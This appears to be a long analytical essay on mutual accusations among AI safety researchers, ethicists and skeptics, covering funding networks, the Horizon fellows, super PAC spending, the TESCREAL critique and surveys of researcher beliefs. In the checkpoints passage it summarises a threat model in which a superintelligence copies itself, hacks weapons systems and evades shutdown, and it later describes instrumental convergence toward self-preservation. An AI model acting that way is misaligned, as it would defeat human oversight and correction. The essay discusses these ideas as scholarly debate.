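Funding records can show that one group reached officials whom others couldn't, or that a donor's interests decided what people studied. They can also reveal a conflict of interest, where someone stands to gain from reaching a particular conclusion. But that conclusion may still be true, and the person may still believe it.

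A donor can make a view more prominent by funding people who already hold it, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly divided over whether AI could cause human extinction, and each writes one paper a year. A worried donor then pays 40 of the worried researchers to work full-time, and each now writes four. The worried half publishes 170 papers a year and the other half 50, so 77% of the literature expresses worry. The researchers are all sincere and still evenly divided, but an official who reads the literature will think that most experts are worried.

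To show insincerity, an accuser needs evidence beyond the funding itself, such as private messages that contradict public statements, or opinions that change when the funding does. Evidence of sincerity includes having held a belief before the money arrived, or having given something up for it.

### Did donors build a closed field?

Ahmed and colleagues did an ethnographic study of the safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions in *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close networks and shared jargon give a fairly small group outsized influence on policy, and that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. The danger is a monoculture, in which everyone makes the same mistakes because they learned from the same people.

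One ordinary way funders influence research is by offering a prize for the best answer to a question they choose, which attracts people to that question. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths.

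However, "closed" is too strong a word for the field's formal publications. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count, safety papers refer to ethics more often than ethics papers refer to safety. That count left out the forums that Ahmed and colleagues observed, so both descriptions could be accurate. As a practical remedy, *Epistemic Norms* proposes requiring researchers to share their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can check the work.

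Some people in the safety community also complain about its funders. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote in 2023 that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigns because such campaigns could reduce their influence with AI companies. If so, the donors' strategy narrowed the debate even among people who share their fears.

### The Horizon fellows

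The most specific accusation came in October 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through a fellowship program run by the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit. Politico said the network was pushing policymakers to prioritize the risk of an AI apocalypse, which could crowd out other concerns and benefit companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), who summarized the report for Fortune, named OpenAI and Anthropic among those companies.

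Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows could end up writing rules in which their funder had a stake (Washington Examiner, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). Horizon replied that the program does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for ideology. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, told Politico that Horizon's staff had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, before they could set up their own organization and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine.

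These replies explain who picks the fellows, but not why a funder with strong views on AI risk supports the program. A program doesn't need to screen for ideology if most of the people who hear about it and apply already share one.

The reporting shows that the fellows had a level of access few ethics organizations could match, since few could place a dozen people in such offices. It also makes Stretton's conflict of interest plausible. To show that the fellows crowded out other concerns, reporters would have to trace the fellows' work, for example by comparing drafts of a bill before and after a fellow worked on it. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the fellows were insincere. The accusation is more worrying if they were sincere, because a funder doesn't have to instruct people who already agree with it.

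### Do companies sell fear?

Critics also say that AI companies warn of extinction to make their products look powerful or to achieve regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability, told Politico that if governments require a license to build advanced AI, only some companies will be able to get one, and the rules will entrench them.

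Licensing can favor large companies because the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose that complying with a license costs $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the license, while a startup with $20 million spends half. The large company could benefit overall, even if it finds compliance a burden.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar charge from the opposite political direction. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor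 accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and emphasized his common ground with Vice President JD Vance, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's science council, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. He said they should stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would take precedence over product liability. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also questioned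 the independence of METR, the nonprofit that evaluated Anthropic's research.

The request to cooperate is weak evidence about motives, because companies need permission to coordinate whether they want a cartel or sincerely fear a race and won't stop alone. Replacing liability with approval would be stronger evidence, because it could reduce what a company owes when its product causes harm. Sacks has a point about METR whether or not money changes hands, because METR depends on Anthropic for internal data, and Anthropic kept much of that data out of the published assessment.

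Unlike Sacks, who thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, thinks it wants too little. He calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that the company is restraining its own development. Sacks and Legum could both be partly right if Anthropic favored rules that are burdensome for small rivals but easy for itself. Checking this would require reading the rules it supports to see who has to comply.

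None of this necessarily applies to safety researchers outside the companies. People were warning about machines escaping human control long before anyone sold language models, so the companies did not invent the fear, even if some of them now profit from it. Häggström's complaint that the companies' leaders race ahead despite their own warnings is a better criticism, because it concerns what they do. Amodei and his competitors may believe their warnings and still give in to competitive pressure.

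### Did company money tame academic ethics?

AI ethics faces a similar accusation from people who share many of its concerns. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare how large technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies once did. They argue that this funding helps a company look socially responsible, influences universities' events and decisions, steers individual scientists' research plans, and helps the company find academics receptive to its views. They want universities to discuss whether to accept the money, and on what conditions.

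Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications, in a passage that Hendrix (2024) quotes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. They also apply this argument to the culture of AI safety.

Ethicists constantly attack technology companies, and Google employees co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", which is evidence against the accusation that funding has tamed them. But Gebru's exit from Google after that paper is also evidence for the accusation, because it showed other employees what might happen to them. Some ethicists clearly speak freely, but we can't infer from their work how many papers went unwritten because an author was worried about a grant.

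By the same test, Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison with the tobacco industry supports the claim of a conflict of interest and suggests that company money probably influences research agendas. It does not establish that technology companies have the same intentions as tobacco companies, because two industries can use the same methods for different reasons. It also doesn't show that a funded ethicist's findings are wrong, since a study of biased software may be correct even if the company that made the software paid for it. A stronger test would compare the same researchers' work before and after they received company money, to check whether they changed subjects or softened their conclusions.

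Foundation money creates incentives too. An ethicist who says that extinction research takes resources from work on present harms may be competing with safety groups for the same philanthropists' money. That is a reason to check the claim against funding data, and the 2023 data did not show ethics organizations losing funding.

### Do skeptics profit from doubt?

Critics accuse skeptics of profiting from contrarianism. A writer whose readers subscribe to hear that AI is overrated has a reason to keep saying so and to play down a result like the Riemann proof. Bender and Hanna called their book *The AI Con*, which makes it awkward for them to back away from that verdict.

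This is a real conflict of interest, but there is little evidence that it determines what skeptics write. Marcus praised the Riemann proof, though his most loyal readers would not have wanted him to. Narayanan and Kapoor replaced the name "AI Snake Oil" with the less marketable "AI as Normal Technology". Bender's argument about meaning dates from 2020, before there was a mass market for books on chatbots. Optimism also pays at least as well, since an investor or executive can make far more from an AI boom than a professor can from a book about one.

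Income also doesn't tell us whether skeptics are right. For that, one has to look at their record.

### "Bought and paid for"

In 2026, attacks on the critics' motives came increasingly from people who wanted fewer rules. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 170 million views. David Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

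Ben Goertzel, who is himself working to build artificial general intelligence, found that Coxon had belonged to an organized group of people who fear AI before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he describes the resignation as part of a well-planned media campaign, but also says that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Both can be true, since people who believe in a cause often plan publicity for it. Coxon's earlier membership counts against the idea that someone paid him to be afraid. So does the timing of his resignation, since he was widely reported to have left two months before his equity vested.

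Wang's article in the conservative student paper The Stanford Review concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which about 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter. Wang links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through past jobs, a conference talk, forum accounts and political donations. One of those leaders, Page Hedley, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received the FTX money.

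But FTX collapsed in 2022, and Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after the money had arrived. The chain shows that people in a small field know one another and have often worked for the same funders. It doesn't explain why more than a thousand employees signed a request to slow down their own employers. Wang does have evidence that the letter was organized, which would matter if the signatories had presented it as spontaneous, but the letter acknowledged the nonprofits' support.

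Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, makes the same accusation against critics of safety advocates. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine kinds of attack on safety advocates, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. Much of the posting came from accounts tied to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry-backed political groups. He concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny, and that some of the most active critics have no known industry ties.

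Johnston's method has the same weakness as Wang's. He searched for tweets that fit the narrative, so he can't say what share of the criticism came from industry. Opponents would also have posted more after a widely discussed resignation, whether or not they had coordinated. He shows that people with a stake in light regulation spread the attacks widely, but they may well believe what they posted.

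For years, ethicists objected to a billionaire-backed network that promotes fear of extinction. Opponents of regulation now use much the same argument against AI rules in general, which is a problem for ethicists in particular.

### The rival super PACs

The clearest figures come from the 2026 midterm elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks that spent heavily on AI policy. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

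| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything they spent in the primaries.

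AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as parts of a single industry operation. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the election, including groups that don't disclose their donors.

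The complaint is fair as a criticism of money in politics, since both networks give a few rich people more influence than ordinary voters. But it is too simple as an account of the industry's motives, because people from OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides. Commercial rivalry could explain some of this, and so could a sincere disagreement about regulation.

Anthropic's money is the best support for the claim that safety campaigns serve a company. According to Sledge, Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it go to elections. The gift can still help campaigns, because covering a group's other costs can free up other donors' money for them. Leading the Future's money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the group routed more than $30 million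 through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after employees objected. They also report that safety donors, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, had organized against Leading the Future. The employees' opposition is hard to explain if everyone simply follows their employer's interests.

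The spending also bought little. Leading the Future's affiliates put $4.8 million into a Senate race in South Carolina and lost, and most Republicans backed by either network also lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' anger over data centers with helping the Democrats win. On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public hostility to the industry goes beyond what paid advocates created, though many of those voters were worried about electricity bills and water rather than extinction.

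## What unfair arguments does each side accuse the others of?

Accusations about motives often come with accusations about how people argue. Critics say that safety researchers tell stories nobody could disprove, that ethicists attack people instead of claims, and that skeptics raise their standards whenever AI meets them. Most of these charges fit particular statements but are unfair when applied to whole communities. The most ambitious charge comes from Gebru and Torres. They make a good case that an unusual set of ideas, which they call TESCREAL, influenced the founders of several AI companies, but that influence can't show whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

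### Stories that nobody can disprove

According to Bristow and colleagues, ethicists object that safety researchers put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence. This comes close to accusing the researchers of making unfalsifiable claims, which no possible evidence could count against. The argument over whether people could stop a dangerous machine in time is a good test of this accusation.

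Swoboda and colleagues call the optimistic position the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligent machine could kill everyone, people would have to build it, let it run without the energy and chips they supply, automate the economy, let it get hold of weapons and fail to switch it off. They could change course at any of these points. Steven Pinker's advice is "don't build one". In their Noema essay, Richards and his co-authors argue that such a machine would need people as much as people need plants for oxygen, so it would want to preserve humanity. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?"

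Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence, by definition, far surpasses people in almost every field, including persuasion and hacking. It could make money on financial markets, break into weapons systems, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. The charge is fair here, because one can answer any obstacle a critic proposes by saying that a sufficiently clever machine would get around it, even though cleverness doesn't guarantee success. A chess champion who starts with only a king and a few pawns will lose to an ordinary club player.

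Safety researchers have a better reply to the suggestion that people simply won't build a dangerous machine, because it rests on evidence that people can check. New models have had abilities their developers didn't expect, researchers still struggle to interpret what happens inside them, and no lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. The reply would be much weaker if labs began to stop work whenever a test found a dangerous ability.

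### Marketing disguised as a warning

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and presents them as a threat. Belshaw found the term through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg sells to Meta's investors (*Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*). A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds is repeating Zuckerberg's sales pitch.

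Many critics say the same about warnings of extinction. Duran (2026) asks in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* whether the story of a machine that saves or destroys humanity is a "massive marketing scheme" for seizing natural resources and power. Swoboda and colleagues answer that frightening people would be a risky way to sell a product, because frightened legislators are more likely to regulate it.

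Whether a warning is criti-hype depends on where its evidence comes from. Someone who cites a chief executive's prediction as proof of danger deserves the label, but Yudkowsky doesn't, because he was warning about superintelligence long before OpenAI existed. The charge also applies to some ethicists. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports Vinsel's 2024 complaint that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions instead of the ones already hurting people. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that people who protest against "AI" as if it were a single agent reinforce the companies' hype.

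According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethicists want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers could easily agree, because a warning can be true and still give those companies good publicity.

### The TESCREAL argument

The most serious charge against safety researchers is that they share a hidden ideology. Torres coined "TESCREAL" while writing a paper with Gebru, because many of the people they discussed belonged to several movements at once. Torres set out the argument in June 2023 in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and the paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

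| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to gain abilities far beyond today's, such as indefinitely long lives |
| Extropianism | The first organized transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s and 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a sudden leap in technology |
| Cosmism | People will merge with machines, settle space and re-engineer the universe |
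| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better; its community formed around the website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should find and fund the ways of doing the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres start from the fact that the movements share members. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity and helped found longtermism. Bostrom's institute also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, as Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

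The overlap among the leaders is real, but Torres sets a low bar by calling anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies a "TESCREAList". Torres also describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism, and longtermism as an offshoot of effective altruism, so a single strong belief can link a person to two ideologies. A few famous examples also don't show how common the beliefs are. That would require a survey of AI researchers to test whether those who accept longtermism, for example, are much more likely than their colleagues to accept transhumanism.

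Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle to eugenics. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they distinguish two waves of eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Later eugenicists hoped that genetic engineering and other new technologies could improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves because it was developed by 20th-century eugenicists, including the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru said she had expected something subtle and was surprised to find "a direct link to eugenics".

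Transhumanists usually answer that they want people to choose their own enhancements, while the old eugenicists relied on coercion. Torres doubts that the choice would remain free in practice. Gebru and Torres also say that the old prejudices survive, pointing to the community's preoccupation with IQ and to members who cite Charles Murray, whom the two critics consider a racist. One of the existential risks Bostrom once listed was that less intelligent people might have more children. He had also sent a racist email to an Extropian mailing list. According to Torres, he later apologized for a slur in it but did not withdraw its claim about race and intelligence.

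Last, they connect the bundle to the race to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", also wrote a cosmist manifesto. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, called a longtermist book "a close match for my philosophy". Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google want profits, but thinks the ideologies are just as essential to explaining why companies pursue AGI.

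Gebru and Torres conclude from this that the AGI project is unsafe. They reason that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can say what it should and shouldn't be used for. They argue that engineers should therefore build tools with defined purposes. This is probably the strongest part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the paper's claims about Huxley, Galton or transhumanism.

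### What can a belief's origin show?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, two basic methods of statistics. Ethicists use them to show that software treats some groups worse than others, and Galton's prejudices don't make those findings false. Similarly, a machine could escape human control even if the first person to worry about it had terrible opinions.

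*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns this kind of argument against Gebru and Torres by tracing their rhetoric to 20th-century debates about determinism and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Even if that history is correct, it doesn't show that their claims are wrong.

Origins matter more when we have to take people's word for something. If ten researchers put the risk of extinction at 20%, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached that number independently than if they all learned it from the same mentor. Origins can also explain why a group prefers certain goals. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on the TESCREAL paper, argues that the bundle's promise to liberate all of humanity leaves out Black and marginalized people. A community that offers to protect humanity should be able to answer that criticism, however likely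 catastrophe is.

The founders' own statements are good evidence that these ideas helped start some companies, but the ideas' current influence is much harder to judge. Gebru and Torres relied on the writings of leading figures, reporting about money and organizations, and histories of eugenics. To separate the effect of ideology from that of profit, they would need to compare companies whose founders held these beliefs with companies whose founders didn't. Jaiswal notes that Gebru and Torres don't claim everyone who works on AGI shares the ideologies. According to Globaia's guide to the paper, many people in AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

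The same ideas can also lead people in opposite directions. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) observes that longtermism can motivate both the pursuit of AGI and criticism of it. Yudkowsky wants to halt advanced AI, while Marc Andreessen, quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's gate in April 2026, Torres described the conflict between doomers and accelerationists as a family quarrel, according to RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). But knowing that someone belongs to this family doesn't tell us whether that person will try to stop advanced AI or speed it up.

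### Is the bundle guilt by association?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that Torres writes as if "everyone who believes one of these ideas believes in all the rest". An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become a posthuman or colonize space. Brennan agrees that the TESCREAL concept can help outsiders, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

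Brennan also objects that Torres treats thought experiments as plans. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better for one person to be tortured for 50 years than for an unimaginably large number of people to get a speck in the eye. Philosophers use such puzzles to test where their principles fail, and nobody could act on this one. Torres has a stronger example in Yudkowsky's support for military strikes on data centers to delay AGI, even at the risk of nuclear war, because that was a policy proposal. Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research but hasn't explained how to enforce it without threatening force. This is a good defense of the proposal, but in making it Brennan concedes that the group's beliefs can have serious consequences.

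At the end of the essay, Brennan attributes Torres's criticism to a complete rejection of technological progress. Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation, but Brennan's explanation is another argument from origins, since a person who dislikes technology can still be right about who influenced OpenAI.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticize the bundle from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, an essay linked to their appearance on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They complain that Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing of each philosophy. This is fair, but calling the bundle a "conspiracy theory" goes too far, because much of the evidence consists of affiliations that people announced themselves, as Andreessen did when he put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

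Bristow and colleagues try to keep what is useful in the argument by borrowing the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which is general, and a conception, which is one detailed version of it. Someone can reject a conception of AI safety in which AGI is humanity's destiny and still accept the concept of preventing AI disasters. Gebru and Torres's evidence is mostly about that conception.

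### Insults and refusals to engage

Safety researchers complain that ethicists often use insults instead of giving reasons. Bristow and colleagues list several, including "pseudo-religious" and "untethered from reality". At the 2023 Truthdig event, Gebru said of Rationalists, "They're like robots."

Ethicists can reply that people who want to guide humanity's future should expect questions about their values. This justifies asking about Bostrom's remark on fertility, since it was part of his published account of existential risk. It doesn't justify the comparison with robots, and Bostrom's old email is irrelevant to whether engineers can control AI. Some of the abuse has gone the other way, with Torres receiving death threats and harassment, which Brennan condemns.

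The accusation that ethicists refuse to discuss whether the risk is real also has some basis. Gebru said that she reads this literature only "when I absolutely have to" and that the people who write it were keeping her from doing her job. Researchers are free to work on other questions, but someone who declines to examine the case for a risk has weak grounds for calling it a fantasy.

Some critics make the safety argument easier to reject by presenting it as a religious belief. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) describes AGI or superintelligence as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings" and compares the belief in it to a cult. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, the Catholic writer Sammons (2026) likewise calls the TESCREAL movement a new religion. Some people in the industry do talk about a machine god, but the safety argument requires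 only a system that is very good at planning, has the wrong goals and can resist correction.

Melanie Mitchell does engage with that argument. She told El País in 2024 that she doubted a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Safety researchers answer that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, which they call instrumental convergence. For example, a machine can't finish any task once people have switched it off. The two sides can argue about how such systems would behave without bringing up who funded or inspired the other.

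Other critics argue that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or gullible. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. Since society already has reasons to guard against those failings, these critics see little need to spend much on studying rogue machines. Swoboda and colleagues respond by imagining several research groups that each act responsibly but whose combined results create a danger. Nobody is at fault in that case, so human frailty isn't always the cause. If we call any such accident a human failing anyway, the argument becomes true of every technology and can no longer help us decide what to do.

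They add that people may need to study the worst scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They are right that the argument doesn't make such research unnecessary. But critics could reasonably defend a more modest version, that money should go first to measures such as outside inspection of labs, which guard against both careless people and rogue machines.

Swoboda and colleagues found many objections to existential risk in interviews and opinion pieces but few in scholarly work, so they reconstructed the popular arguments without trying to match any one critic's exact position. They concluded that all three arguments they examined, including the distraction argument, were inadequate. But none of the three includes the claim that superintelligence is impossible, so the analysis does not address the skeptics' main objection.

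### Do skeptics move the goalposts?

Moving the goalposts means demanding something new after an opponent has met the original demand. People often accuse skeptics of this when AI passes a test and the skeptics then say the test never mattered. Safety researchers also accuse their critics of denying abilities that AI has already shown. One example, listed by Bristow and colleagues, is calling language models "spicy autocorrect".

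Accusing Marcus of moving the goalposts over the Riemann proof is less fair than it looks. He praised the result and then played down what it meant for AI in general, but he already held in 2024 that proof-checking software gives mathematics a special advantage. An August essay on Schneier's website ranked AI far below experienced mathematicians, and the charge would be fairer against its author if he or she now said that solving open problems had never been part of the comparison.

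Bender has also kept the same standard, since her argument about meaning never depended on test results. In her encyclopedia article, she adds that the term "AI" covers unrelated programs for playing chess, predicting the shapes of proteins and transcribing speech, so success at one is no reason to credit "AI" with the others. This is a good reply to anyone who cites a chess program as evidence about chatbots. It works less well for current language models, because a single model can write code, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

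Changing a test isn't always dishonest. If a model passes because the questions were in its training data, researchers should write new questions. Skeptics could avoid much of the suspicion by saying in advance which result would change their minds, and forecasters who expect superintelligence should do the same.

### "Doomer", "Luddite" and other labels

"Doomer" can be useful shorthand for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Used as a reply, it lets the speaker avoid finding out what the other person thinks. The same label covers someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster and wants better testing, and Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die if development continues as it is. Safety researchers have contributed to the problem by calling a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe "p(doom)". Bristow and colleagues report that some safety researchers now want their peers to drop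 the phrase.

"Luddite" is an older insult that applies to almost any critic of technology. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, largely because employers were using them to cut wages. The insult misrepresents their dispute over wages as a fear of progress. In a 2016 report for the Columbia Journalism Review, Sara Watson wrote that technology criticism brings to mind "loom-smashing Luddites and told-you-so Cassandras". She wanted critics to answer the stereotype by proposing alternatives.

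That is good advice, but people who use the label should also explain why a particular proposal is wrong. Safety researchers once avoided discussing a slowdown because they feared the label, although nobody had successfully argued against one.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethical language to look responsible while avoiding real change. For example, a company might publish principles and appoint an ethics board, overrule the board whenever its advice would cost money, and tell legislators that the board makes binding rules unnecessary. Critics make a similar charge of "safetywashing" against safety research. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability".

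A researcher who thinks human extinction matters more than biased hiring software, says so openly and works on preventing it may have the wrong priorities, but isn't ethics washing. The same is true of an ethicist who considers extinction a fantasy. To show that an organization is ethics washing, a critic has to find a gap between what it says and what it does, and some sign that the talk helps it avoid pressure to change.

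Swoboda and colleagues mention two cases that illustrate the difference. In February 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline for further testing after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Google was probably protecting its reputation, but it did more than talk, because it gave up a feature at least temporarily. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that restrictive agreements prevented employees from warning regulators about safety risks. If they were right, OpenAI was publicly promising to develop AI responsibly while making it harder for outsiders to check.

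## How far apart are their beliefs, and does structured debate narrow the gap?

People easily suspect bad faith when they can't imagine anyone honestly holding an opponent's beliefs. AI researchers disagree greatly about the chance of catastrophe, but surveys don't show them divided into two camps, each with a single worry. Debate seems to improve understanding more than it changes minds. In one test, 22 people on two sides argued for eight weeks. The gap between the sides' median estimates of existential risk shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, partly because of outside news.

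### What do AI researchers worry about?

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one of the best-known surveys, the research group AI Impacts questioned people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. More than half said that false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Both kinds of worry were common, but these figures alone don't show that the same people held both.

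Ethicists may have had little influence on those results. Margaret Mitchell, now at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey did not draw on the top AI ethics venues. She was invited herself but ignored the email, as she usually does when strangers write to ask her for more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior researchers and people keen to be heard.

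A larger survey seems to show much less fear of catastrophe. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of more than 4,000 AI researchers, collected in summer 2024 according to the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). When asked in an open question what single thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk.

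The headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) misrepresents this result. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still name disinformation instead, because it is already happening. A question that allows only one answer would make the two worries look mutually exclusive even if everybody had both. Karanam, a member of the survey team, goes almost as far as the headline, answering the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not." The survey does show that few researchers put extinction first, which matters when a handful of famous scientists speak for the field.

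According to Tech Brew (2025), the survey also found that people who consider AGI inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks, so expecting powerful AI does not necessarily mean fearing it.

The Forecasting Research Institute is tracking such beliefs over three years through monthly surveys of a panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. In the institute's early results, summarized in *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come.

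The institute corrected one result after readers noticed a mistake. It had reported a 23% probability that AI would match a certain description by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description. Someone who is sure the description will be wrong may still expect 23% of the panel to choose it. In June 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the institute's first repeat of a question from summer 2025. Repeated questions can show whether events change people's minds, but the panel groups people by expertise and forecasting record and doesn't identify ethicists or safety researchers.

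### Does doubt come from not knowing the arguments?

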